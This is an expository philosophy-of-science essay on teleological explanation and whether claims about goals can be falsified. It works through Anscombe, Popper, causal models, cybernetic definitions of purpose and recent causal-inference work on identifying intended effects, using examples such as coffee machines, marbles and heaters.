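# Teleological explanation in agents and whether claims of goal-directed behaviour can be falsified

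## What is a teleological explanation, and what would refute one?

A teleological explanation accounts for something by saying what it was for. The name comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal. An example is "She put a coin in the machine to get a coffee." Such explanations don't require human deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider's movements can have an aim for the spider, and so allow a kind of teleological explanation. People routinely explain one another's behaviour this way, as well as that of animals and machines. Physicists have mostly avoided teleological explanations since the seventeenth century. Whether they have a place in science depends largely on whether any evidence could count against them.

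When a customer puts a coin into a coffee machine, she gets a coffee, has one coin less, and causes the machine to use some water and electricity. These effects normally occur together, but only the coffee explains why she put the coin in. Compagno (2024) gives this example in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* and describes what he calls the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, which is that someone who knew every effect of an act would still not know which of them the agent was after. The effects she acts to bring about are intended, and the others are side effects, even if she foresees them, as she does the loss of her coin. Compagno separates the two by asking what she would have done if an effect had been missing. She would probably keep paying if the machine used no electricity, but she would stop if it made no coffee.

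### Anscombe's two "why" questions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave this distinction its modern form. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives a pair of exchanges that bring it out. The lights in the house went out. Why? We blew a fuse. That answer names a cause. He suddenly left the lecture and went back to his office. Why? He needed more coffee. That answer gives his reason. (Speaks also lists a use of "Why?" that asks for evidence, as when someone wants to know how you know what the cafeteria is serving. It plays no part here.)

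The same event can have both a causal and a teleological explanation. *Final models* (Compagno, 2023) gives the example of a pot of water that boils because the stove under it is on, and also boils in order to cook noodles. The teleological explanation doesn't compete with the causal one or suggest that the water heated itself. Explanations of what people do aren't always teleological. Anscombe's example is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", which mentions no goal.

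In Anscombe's best-known case, a man at a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling the tank of a house and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people inside. These are all descriptions of a single act. If asked why he is moving his arm, he gives the next description, and if asked why again, he gives the one after. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that this order is the reverse of the agent's reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means. If the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, then on Anscombe's account the poisoning is not among the answers that make an action intentional. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are.

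If he could, nothing he did would count against his word, and we couldn't ask the question about spiders. Anscombe offers a firmer test, which is that someone doing P in order that Q must treat the admission "but if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, quotes a passage in which she gives two remarks that contradict an intention, that Q won't happen even if you do P and that Q will happen whether you do P or not. If the customer is told that the machine has run out of coffee, or that a colleague is already bringing her one, and she believes it but still puts the coin in, her action counts against the explanation "to get a coffee".

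### Does the end reach back in time?

The coffee comes after the coin, so if the coffee explains the coin, a later event seems to be producing an earlier one. That would break a rule Compagno states outright, that effects cannot influence their causes.

To say that she put the coin in to get a coffee is to say that her act depended on what she thought it would lead to. She has bought coffee here before, the light on the machine is green, and she expects the usual result. All of this is in place before she moves her hand, so the explanation doesn't need the coffee to cause anything. The worry comes from reading "to get a coffee" as a claim that it did. But the explanation would still be true if the machine jammed after the coin dropped and no coffee ever appeared, and a coffee that never existed can't have caused anything.

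Compagno makes the same point about stoves. Boiling water does not turn a stove on, but people who have no water to boil usually won't turn one on. The act of switching on the stove therefore depends on an effect of the stove, even though the stove's state does not. So he distinguishes the state of a thing from somebody's act of putting it in that state, as causal modellers already do for other reasons. Philosophers still dispute whether the desire that precedes an act is a cause of it, as Donald Davidson argued against Anscombe, but neither position requires the coffee to affect the past.

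### Falsifiability and auxiliary assumptions

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory, unlike other theories, has potential falsifiers, meaning that it makes claims about the world that observation might show to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his standard example of a theory that fails this test, a psychoanalytic theory of motives. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, another jumps in to save it, and a psychoanalyst can trace both acts to the same unconscious desire, repressed in the murderer and sublimated in the rescuer. Because the theory is compatible with anything a person might do, no behaviour counts as evidence for it. A teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by its goal, is open to the same objection unless it rules out something the agent might do.

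What does "she put the coin in to get a coffee" rule out? Nothing that happened on that occasion, since the coin, the coffee and the lost money are all there whichever of them she wanted. It rules out things she would have done in other circumstances. An investigator who wants to test it has to spread it over many occasions, for example as "whenever she believes that no coffee will come, she keeps her coin." That is a universal statement, and one payment to a machine she believes to be empty contradicts it. (People are erratic, so in practice investigators usually compare how often she pays under each condition, and the refutation becomes a statistical one.)

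The prediction depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. If she does pay the empty machine, she may not have been after coffee, but she may also not have read the notice, or may have taken it for yesterday's. This is an instance of the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Scientists can rarely test a hypothesis alone, because they need auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction out of it, and when the prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis or with any of those assumptions. Here the assumptions include that she knows what the coin will do, that she still wants what she wanted yesterday, and that she is free to walk past.

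Popper accepted the point but distinguished rescues that make new predictions from ad hoc ones, which make none. When Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, and worked out where it should be. In 1846 they found Neptune. "She hadn't seen the notice" meets Popper's standard, because one can point the notice out to her and see whether she now keeps the coin. "Some part of her still hoped for coffee" meets it only if somebody says what she would do differently without the hope.

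Formal work on purposes has to state its auxiliary assumptions explicitly. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, and that outside conditions stay roughly constant while it acts. The assumption about knowledge is important because it rules out agents who are wrong about causes. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno says that if someone performs magical rites to stay healthy, the intention would leave no observable trace, because the rites have no real effect. That seems too strong. If the man were persuaded that rites do nothing for health, he might well give them up, which would be evidence about what they were for. To identify the intention, an investigator has to stop insisting that the agent's causal beliefs are correct and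 guess at the mistaken ones, which adds another auxiliary assumption to defend.

### Three different claims

So far the claim under test has named a specific end. People who argue about purposes often shift from that claim to two others: that a person, animal or machine has *some* goal, and that there is an agent at all. If she paid for the sake of the coffee, then she has some goal, so the claim that names the coffee is stronger. Refuting it does not refute the claim that she has some goal.

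"She has some goal" is an existential statement, true if her behaviour serves at least one goal. Popper pointed out that such statements can't be falsified on their own, since failing to find unicorns here doesn't prove there are none elsewhere. To apply this to goals, let D be a record of what she did in a finite number of situations, and let F(g) be the set of records that a goal g, together with the auxiliary assumptions, rules out. D refutes g if it belongs to F(g), so it refutes "she has some goal in the set G" only if it belongs to F(g) for *every* g in G. But for any record, an unrestricted G contains a goal that permits it, if only the goal of doing exactly those things in exactly those situations. So no record belongs to every F(g), and no finite run of observations refutes the claim that she has some goal.

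Restricting G changes the result. Suppose an investigator allows only three goals for the customer and watches her at four machines, each of which she understands. The first is ordinary. The second has run out of coffee but still takes the coin and heats the water. The third makes coffee and returns the coin. The fourth runs on gas and needs no electricity.

| Her supposed goal | Ordinary machine | No coffee left | Returns the coin | Runs on gas |
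|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get a coffee | inserts coin | refrains | inserts coin | inserts coin |
| To be rid of a coin | inserts coin | inserts coin | refrains | inserts coin |
| To use up electricity | inserts coin | inserts coin | inserts coin | refrains |

Suppose she uses the ordinary machine but declines to use the empty one or the one that returns the coin. If she wanted coffee, she should have used the machine that returns the coin. If she wanted to lose a coin or burn electricity, she should have used the empty one. Her two refusals therefore refute the claim that she has one of these three goals.

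They haven't shown that she has no goal. Perhaps she wants a coffee that she has paid for, because she is honest and suspects that the machine is faulty. That goal is plausible and fits everything she did. If she then refuses the gas machine too, somebody can propose that she wants a paid-for coffee from an electric machine, and logically this could go on forever. We therefore have to fix the list of admissible goals before making the observations, and on grounds that don't depend on them. Existential claims in the natural sciences become testable in much the same way. "There is an element with atomic number 72" was of little use to anyone looking for it until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, and chemists then found hafnium.

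The claim that an agent is at work concerns where the data came from. In Compagno's 2023 paper, the investigator decides to treat an event as an action, and the method can then find the action's ends but can't establish whether the event was one. Compagno and Zennaro derive a test for an agent's presence, which relies on patterns in the data that the known causes can't produce. Such patterns are evidence for an agent if the account of the causes is trusted. They acknowledge that the absence of such patterns doesn't rule an agent out, because an agent that gave a variable exactly the values it would have taken anyway would leave no trace in the data. They compare this case to the old puzzle of the anaesthetised arm that falls and the arm that its owner lowers at exactly the same speed.

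In a passage that Compagno quotes in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, the French molecular biologist Jacques Monod calls it "obviously impossible to imagine an experiment" that would prove that no purpose exists anywhere in nature. He took the refusal to explain by final causes as a postulate on which science rests and which nobody could ever demonstrate. Yet he also thought that objectivity obliges biologists to recognise that organisms pursue ends, and he saw a deep contradiction in this. As with other existential claims, no number of failed searches can refute "There is purpose somewhere in nature". Most of the useful work on purposes concerns specific claims that lack this immunity, such as "This animal pressed this lever for this food".

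### The vocabulary of causal models

To say exactly what a claimed goal rules out, an investigator needs a way to write down what causes what. Much of the recent work uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework. A stock example is that there are more shark attacks on days when ice cream sells well.

Nobody thinks that ice cream provokes sharks. Hot weather sells ice cream, and it also sends swimmers into the sea, where the sharks are. A *causal graph* shows this with arrows from causes to effects and no loops:

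ice cream sales ← hot weather → swimmers → shark attacks

A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable. The equation determines the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from an outside influence specific to that variable. The model also includes a probability distribution for each outside influence. The equation for sales would include the weather and, as the outside influence, whatever else changes sales from day to day, such as a broken freezer.

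Some invented numbers will help. Half of all days are hot. The kiosk has high sales on 90% of hot days and 10% of cold ones. An attack happens on 10% of hot days and 1% of cold ones (a beach to avoid). Somebody who merely looks at the records will find that 90% of high-sales days were hot, so that

P(attack | high sales) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091.

On low-sales days the figure is 0.019. Ice cream looks dangerous. But suppose that a researcher gives ice cream away every day of the year, whatever the weather. This is an *intervention*, written do(high sales). It replaces the equation for sales with a fixed value, which deletes the arrow from weather to sales, and it leaves every other equation as it was. Now hot and cold days count equally:

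P(attack | do(high sales)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055.

If the researcher shuts the kiosk all year, the answer is again 0.055, so sales don't affect attacks. This is Pearl's contrast between seeing and doing.

Three small patterns make up every larger graph. In a *chain*, one thing leads to another through a middle link, as weather leads to attacks through swimmers. A *fork* is a common cause of two effects, as weather is of sales and swimmers. In both patterns the two ends are normally correlated, and the correlation disappears once the middle variable is held fixed. For example, on hot days the attack rate is 10% however much ice cream the kiosk sells. A *collider* is a common effect of two causes. The causes are normally uncorrelated, but become correlated once the effect is held fixed. Suppose the lifeguards close the beach after a shark attack or a sewage spill, and for no other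 reason, and that attacks and spills are unrelated. Among the days when the beach was closed, any day without a spill must have had an attack.

The *Markov condition* connects such graphs to data. It is the assumption that variables the graph separates, in the ways just described, are statistically independent in the records. Compagno and Zennaro ensure that it holds by assuming that the graph has no loops and that the outside influences are independent of one another. Because of this condition, data can count against a causal graph. If attacks on hot days were twice as common when sales were high, we would have to reject either the ice cream graph or one of those two background assumptions.

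Causal models also face a version of the Duhem problem. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) asks when a real action should count as a given intervention in a model, and shows that one tempting answer is circular. Suppose that giving away ice cream does lead to more shark attacks, contrary to the graph. A defender of the graph may reply that the giveaway also drew crowds to the beach, so it wasn't a clean intervention on sales. That could well be true, and counting the swimmers would settle it. But if the defender counts an action as do(high sales) *only* when the results match what the model predicts for do(high sales), no experiment can refute the model. Every test of a purpose relies on a causal model, so it has the same weakness.

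The last term is the *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Unlike an intervention, which concerns days in general, a counterfactual concerns a particular day whose outcome is already known. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, that outcome carries information about the background conditions. If a shark attacked someone last Tuesday, when sales were high, we can ask whether the attack would have happened with the kiosk shut. We first infer from the record what Tuesday's outside influences must have been like, including whatever brought the shark in. We then set sales to zero and solve the equations again with those influences unchanged. The attack still happens, with probability 1, although the probability of an attack on an arbitrary day with the kiosk shut is 0.055.

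In these terms, putting a coin in the machine is the middle of a fork, with the coffee, the lighter purse and the used electricity as its branches. Smoking is also the middle of a fork, with pleasure on one branch and tar in the lungs on another. The temperature of a room is a collider, because both the heater and the weather affect it. Any end that an act actually serves is downstream of it in the graph, so the graph contains the candidates for the act's purpose. It doesn't show which candidate is the purpose, and neither does the do operator, which represents somebody setting a variable but not her reason for setting it. Compagno's 2023 paper starts from that gap, with the example of a scientist who switches a stove on and off at random to learn what it does to the water, and whose causal model doesn't include her reason for doing so.

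## Can a purpose be defined by behaviour alone?

From the 1940s, a number of scientists and philosophers tried to define which effect of an act is its purpose by observable behaviour, without mentioning minds. They wanted a single definition that would cover people, falcons and torpedoes. If they had succeeded, claims about purposes would have been as testable as claims about movements.

The crudest definition of this kind is that the goal of behaviour is whatever results from it. This fails because actions have side effects. A customer who buys coffee from a machine also loses a coin and uses electricity, and the definition would make those her goals too. It also leaves no room for failure. If the machine jams and she gets nothing, then getting nothing was her goal. Nobody could ever miss a goal, and no observation could show that she had been trying to get something she didn't get. A better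 definition has to count only some results as goals and allow for goals that aren't reached.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) started the modern discussion with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They proposed to study an object only through its input (outside events that modify it) and its output (changes it produces in its surroundings). Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They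 admit that this definition is vague, and it also excludes almost nothing, since a determined interpreter can find a goal for anything.

Negative feedback makes the definition more precise. A target-seeking torpedo steers by the gap between its heading and the ship's position, so it turns when the ship moves. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error. A clock doesn't qualify because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before visual feedback could correct it.

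The feedback claim can be shown to be false by moving the ship or blocking the signals from it. If the torpedo's course stays the same, the ship was not guiding it. The definition also covers one kind of failure. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, get a stronger signal, turn back, overshoot by more, and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who show no obvious disorder at rest but, when they bring a glass of water to their mouth, swing it more and more widely until the water spills. Neither the machine nor the patient reaches the goal, but their errors depend on where the goal is, which is good evidence of what they were aiming at.

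The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that, on the essay's definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. One of his examples was a compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside.

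Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to their critic the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their essay. They asked what important difference it would make, in analysing a car that follows a man to run him down, whether a person or a mechanism was steering. They also denied that a designer's intentions determine a machine's purpose, since a weapon might persistently pursue people its maker never meant it to kill. They conceded the point about the compass, classing the needle's movement as passive but thinking it desirable to call it purposeful, with north as the goal.

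That concession matters for the standard test case in this literature, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The 1943 definition excludes the marble as passive, because the energy for its movement comes from whoever lifted it up the side. But the same rule makes a bird's soaring flight passive, as the essay says, so a vulture would have no purpose while gliding down to a carcass. Without the rule, the definition would include the marble along with the compass.

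Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, tries to keep the compass out on different grounds. The magnetic field alone fixes where the needle comes to rest, as the wind fixes the direction of a weather vane, whereas a feedback device compares what it senses with a reference value inside it. (He takes this account of feedback from a 1973 book by William Powers, who also built a test of goals on it.) The distinction is a real one, but it may not show in the movements. Suppose a motorised cart senses its distance *x* from a mark and its speed *v*, and pushes itself with the force

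F = −kx − cv,

where k and c are constants. Near the bottom of the bowl, a similar equation describes the marble, with gravity and the slope supplying the first term and friction, roughly, the second. With the right constants the cart and the marble roll home in the same way. An investigator who only displaces them and watches can't tell which one has a goal inside it. He would have to cover the cart's sensor or open the cart up.

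### The same end by many routes

Other writers looked for purpose in a pattern across many trials. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), both relied on the fact that purposeful things reach the same end in different ways. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, distinguishes plasticity from persistence. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when a disturbance, within a certain range, would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in the field, and changes direction when the prey bolts. Von Glasersfeld repeats an observation by the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff about a rat that has learned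 its way through a maze to food. If you flood the maze, the rat swims to the food, using quite different movements.

To define plasticity exactly, Braithwaite called the set of circumstances under which a behaviour reaches a given end its *variancy*, and counted the behaviour as plastic if the set has more than one member. Nagel instead described the state of a system by a list of variables, one for each relevant part, and supposed that the system starts in the goal state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if the others change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. One of his examples is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. A large drink would dilute the blood if the kidneys, muscles and skin did not adjust.

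Under such a definition, a system with a goal must correct any disturbance within the stated range. If the kidneys did nothing after someone drank an ordinary glass of water, that would count against the claim that they regulate the blood. The claim has to specify the range, because otherwise its defenders could place every failure outside it, and nothing would count against the claim.

Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), asked how a response comes to fit its circumstances. An anti-aircraft gun illustrates the question. The aircraft's course when the gunners spot it affects both where the aircraft will be a few seconds later and, through the gunners' instruments, where the gun will point. Suppose there are only three possible courses and three ways to point the gun.

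| Aircraft | Gun aims high | Gun aims level | Gun aims low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs | hit | miss | miss |
| Flies level | miss | hit | miss |
| Dives | miss | miss | hit |

Sommerhoff called a response and its circumstances *directively correlated* with respect to an end if some earlier variable affects both, and changing that variable changes them in matching pairs that lead to the end when no other pairs do. For a gun firing at an aircraft, the causal graph has a fork at the aircraft's earlier course, which affects both the gun's aim and the aircraft's later position, and a collider at the hit, which depends on both. A single hit doesn't establish the correlation, because a gun stuck at level would also hit an aircraft that flew level. To test the correlation, one has to vary the course. If the aircraft climbs and the gun still aims level, the claim is false for that range of courses.

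Within the bowl, the marble is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any starting point, and persistent because it still gets there if nudged on the way. Nagel didn't want to count it as goal-directed, so he borrowed a further condition from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, which requires that the state of one part of the system not determine the state of another part at the same moment. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives Nagel's example of the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel thought the forces displacing and restoring the marble weren't independent in this way, because the laws of motion fix both.

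Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure, and it is hard to see how it excludes the marble. A displaced marble returns to where it was because of the bowl's shape, not the laws of motion alone, since on a flat tray it would stay put. The bowl's shape plays a similar role to the linkage that connects the governor to the engine. If we may disconnect the governor before asking whether its variables are independent, it seems we may also take the marble out of the bowl.

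### Goals that are never reached

An agent can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. After their success with Neptune, astronomers tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, and some spent years looking for it. Because there is no such planet, no signal from it could have guided their telescopes, and no route led to it, let alone several. Yet they were plainly looking for Vulcan. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty, the missing goal object, against the behavioural definitions in the late 1950s.

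He also raised the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. As Tugby explains it, the crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The fact that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared doesn't show that a mouse was its goal, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it wasn't crouching there for cream.

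The difficulty remains even when behaviour succeeds. Whenever a falcon catches a vole, it also reduces the number of voles in the field. It reaches both results from the same starting points and despite the same obstacles, so its behaviour is as plastic and persistent towards one as towards the other, though nobody thinks it is trying to lower the vole population. Observing more ordinary catches doesn't help, because both results occur each time. We could tell which result is the goal only in a situation where one occurs without the other, as when the coffee machine returns the coin.

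Tugby examines the proposal to define goals by what a system *would* do. On this proposal, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, persisting if necessary. But suppose that as the mouse comes out, the owner puts down some salmon, and the cat turns to that instead. The cat had been waiting for a mouse, even though it doesn't catch the one that appears. A famous example from the philosopher C. B. Martin has the same form. A wire seems to be live if current would flow when a conductor touched it, but Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire was live until then, although no current would have flowed.

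One could add that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties must stay the same until it catches the mouse. That deals with the salmon, but not with a hawk that means to kill and regularly only wounds because its prey casts confusing shadows. Nothing in the hawk has changed, so the definition makes wounding its goal. If we add "unless something interferes", the definition amounts only to the claim that the hawk will kill unless something stops it. If we add "unless its goal changes", we use the word we are trying to define.

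Tugby takes this as a reason to doubt that goals reduce to such conditionals. It is much less of an obstacle to testing them, because an experimenter only has to make sure that there is no salmon in the room during the test, whereas a definition has to cover every possible distraction. The salmon makes an auxiliary assumption of the kind Duhem described false, and anyone who says the cat left the hole because of the salmon can check whether it goes back once the dish is empty.

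### Behaving in a certain way because it serves an end

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), proposed that teleological explanations depend on laws under which a behaviour happens whenever it is required for some end, and happens because it is required. We can often find out whether the behaviour is required before seeing whether it happens, so such a law can fail. If a rat can swim and still wants to eat, but stays where it is when the food lies across the water, it isn't following the law. Taylor thought it an empirical question whether laws like this are basic for animals and people, or whether they follow from deeper laws about nerves and muscles that mention no ends.

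The physiologist Denis Noble replied in 1967 that any such law has an equivalent that doesn't mention the goal. We can list all the situations in which B is required for G and describe each by its present features alone, such as where the walls are and how deep the water is. The statement "in every situation on this list, B occurs" makes the same predictions as Taylor's law, so no observation of behaviour could favour Taylor's version.

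That seems right once the list is finished, but an experimenter who has only seen dry mazes won't have put a flooded one on it. If she knows that the rat is after the food, she can predict, before flooding the maze, that the rat will swim. Knowing the goal lets her predict behaviour in situations she hasn't observed, and each of those predictions could turn out wrong. Noble's reply therefore undermines the idea that behaviour could prove ends to be a basic part of nature, but the claim that the rat is after the food remains as falsifiable as before.

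Taylor's formula also gives a better answer about the marble. If the marble rolled into a small hollow halfway up the side of the bowl, it would stay there, even though it would have to climb out to reach the bottom. It rolls wherever the surface under it slopes down, whether or not that leads to the bottom. William James used much the same test in 1890. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, looks for a way round or over it.

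The claim that the marble has a goal can't be defended by saying that the marble is unable to climb and so never had the chance to do what its goal required. A marble is unable to do anything other than what it does, so if that excuse were allowed, no behaviour could count against any goal attributed to it. Saying that the goal was only to get lower doesn't help either, because rolling downhill is getting lower, and the goal then describes the movement without explaining it.

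Larry Wright, another American philosopher, put a similar idea into a shorter formula in the 1970s. A thing does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The word "tends" allows for failure, since putting coins in coffee machines tends to produce coffee even if this machine jams. The word "because" excludes side effects. Paying also tends to leave the customer with less money, but that isn't why she does it. The formula excludes the marble too, because the hollow shows that it would roll downhill even where doing so didn't take it to the bottom. The search for Vulcan is harder to accommodate, because no amount of searching tends to find a planet that doesn't exist. Strictly, then, the astronomers weren't searching for the sake of finding it. Including them would mean saying that they *believed* their searching might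 find it, and belief is not a matter of behaviour alone.

"Because" can also mean more than one thing. Okasha discusses Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton respond to light. Wright took their goal to be a fairly constant light intensity, and thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, since the advantage probably lies in something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. The plankton move because of light if "because" refers to what controls the movement today, but more likely because of safety if it refers to why plankton that moved this way left more descendants. These claims need different evidence, and an experiment with lamps could refute the claim about light without refuting the claim about predators.

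Andrew Woodfield, in *Teleology* (1976), divided theories of goal-directedness into external ones, which define it by behaviour and its relation to the surroundings, and internal ones, which define it by an inner state that produces the behaviour. His own theory was internal. As Okasha summarises it, our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably like wanting. This theory handles the hard cases easily. The astronomers wanted to find Vulcan even though it didn't exist, the cat may want a mouse and not cream, and the marble has no inner state resembling a want.

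Nagel objected that a tadpole has nothing like a desire in it, yet he considered its development into a frog clearly goal-directed. He also objected to the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that a process is goal-directed if an evolved programme, such as a genetic one, guides it. We can't see the programme, Nagel argued, so we must be judging by something else. But Okasha points out that how we recognise a goal-directed process doesn't settle what makes it goal-directed. Doctors diagnosed infections by fever long before anyone could see a bacterium, though a fever is not an infection. Internal theorists can likewise use plasticity and persistence as symptoms of a goal without identifying them with it, but they can't treat the symptoms as conclusive, and they owe some account of how to recognise the inner state. For a thermostat, the philosopher Frederick Adams pointed to the position of the dial,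 which represents the target temperature even if the room never reaches it.

### Degrees and dispositions

Some recent writers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. On this approach, a marble in a bowl is slightly goal-directed and a homing missile much more so, and no orthogonality condition is needed to distinguish them. The biologist Daniel McShea revived persistence and plasticity in 2012 as marks of goal-directedness that come in degrees, and in 2020 he and Lee set out to make them measurable. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against treating such matters as either-or.

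The result depends on which starting points and which outcome the investigator chooses, although counting successes seems a reasonable way to end the argument about the border. Suppose the bowl is 20 centimetres across and stands on a table one metre square. A marble released at random points inside the bowl reaches the bottom every time. If we pick points at random over the whole table, only about 3% of them lie over the bowl (π × 0.1² ≈ 0.031 square metres), so the marble scores 3%. Both figures are correct for their range of starting points. The investigator also has to name the outcome before counting successes, and the count will be the same for any other outcome that always accompanies it. The falcon, for example, scores as well at reducing the number of voles as at catching them. Nor does the count distinguish a failed search from no search, since the astronomers would have scored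 zero at finding Vulcan whether or not they had looked.

Tugby favours a different revival, on which goal-directedness is itself a disposition, or "power", of a complex system. A cat can have a power directed at catching a mouse without ever catching one, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The power explains what the cat would do in various circumstances but doesn't consist in facts about what it would do, so the salmon and the misleading shadows are no longer counterexamples. The account also allows for goals that nobody reaches, though Tugby is unsure whether it can cover goals that are impossible to reach. He leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be to count as goal-directed. If the threshold is low, nearly every power will count, including the marble's.

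This account handles failure better than the others, because it lets the cat's goal consist in something other than success. But it doesn't make the goal easier to identify. A cat has the power to catch mice and the power to drink cream, presumably even while it crouches at the hole, so we still need evidence about which power the crouching comes from. We could test this by plugging the hole while the cat watches. If the cat understands what happened and still stays there, that counts against the claim that its goal is to catch the mouse.

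## What can observation without experiment show about an agent and its goal?

Plugging a mousehole is an experiment, but often nobody can run one. A historian has only documents, and an engineer who suspects that someone is probing a network may have only its logs. They have to work out from these records whether an agent was involved and what its goal was. Compagno's 2023 paper assumes that there is an agent and discusses how to identify its goal, using the example of a heated room.

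### Four goals for one heater

The weather is bad (0) or good (1), and the heater is off (0) or on (1). The room's temperature is the sum of the two, so the room is cold (0), warm (1) or hot (2). The electricity bill is low when the heater is off and high when it is on. The causal graph is

weather → temperature ← heater → bill

with temperature as a collider. Weather and heater can combine in four ways, and each combination settles the temperature and the bill. Any other state, such as a cold room with the heater on, would refute the causal model itself. Since nothing in the graph connects the weather to the heater, the two should also be independent in the records.

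If someone operates the heater to produce one of its effects, each goal they might have rules out some of the states that the causal model allows.

| State | Exactly warm | Never hot | Never cold | Low bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather, heater off (cold, low bill) | excluded | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| Good weather, heater off (warm, low bill) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
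| Bad weather, heater on (warm, high bill) | allowed | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Good weather, heater on (hot, high bill) | excluded | excluded | allowed | excluded |

(One of the paper's tables has the two bills the wrong way round, with a low bill when the heater is on. Its other tables have them right.)

A single day of good weather with the heater on refutes three claims about the occupant's goal: that she wants the room exactly warm, that she wants it never hot, and that she wants a low bill. One day of bad weather with the heater off refutes the fourth. Records alone can therefore refute a claim about a goal, given a causal model and the usual auxiliary assumptions, such as that the occupant didn't leave the heater on by accident.

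It is harder to show that a goal is the right one. Suppose the occupant wants the room exactly warm and always succeeds. Then only two states occur, and the goals "never hot" and "never cold" allow both. Compagno writes that observation can distinguish these goals because they allow different sets of states, but nothing this occupant does will contradict the two weaker ones. Her heating the room every time the weather is bad does count against "never hot", because a person with only that goal would have no reason to do so. If such a person decided by tossing a coin, the chance of her heating the room on all of 20 bad days would be about one in a million. That calculation needs an assumption about what people do when they don't care, which the causal model doesn't supply.

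The records also have to include occasions when one possible goal is achieved without the other. In another of Compagno's examples, a man goes to the cinema and runs into someone he hasn't seen for years. An observer can't tell from one evening whether he went for the film or for the meeting, but might be able to tell from records of many screenings if the other person missed some of them. Similarly, opening a window both lets in fresh air and cools the room, so Compagno suggests collecting data on many windows in different seasons. In a heatwave an open window makes the room hotter, so a person who still opens it is probably not trying to cool down. If two effects have always occurred together, as with the falcon and the voles, an observer can only wait for one to occur without the other, whereas an experimenter can create that situation.

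### What would have happened without the agent

The records may also show that somebody is operating the heater. If the occupant keeps the room at a constant warm temperature, the heater is on whenever the weather is bad and off whenever it is good. The correlation between the heater being on and good weather is then −1, although neither affects the other in the graph. Compagno's *A Counterfactual View of Intention* describes this as controlling for a collider, here the room temperature. The occupant holds it fixed by working the heater, whereas a statistician would do so by selecting days with the same room temperature.

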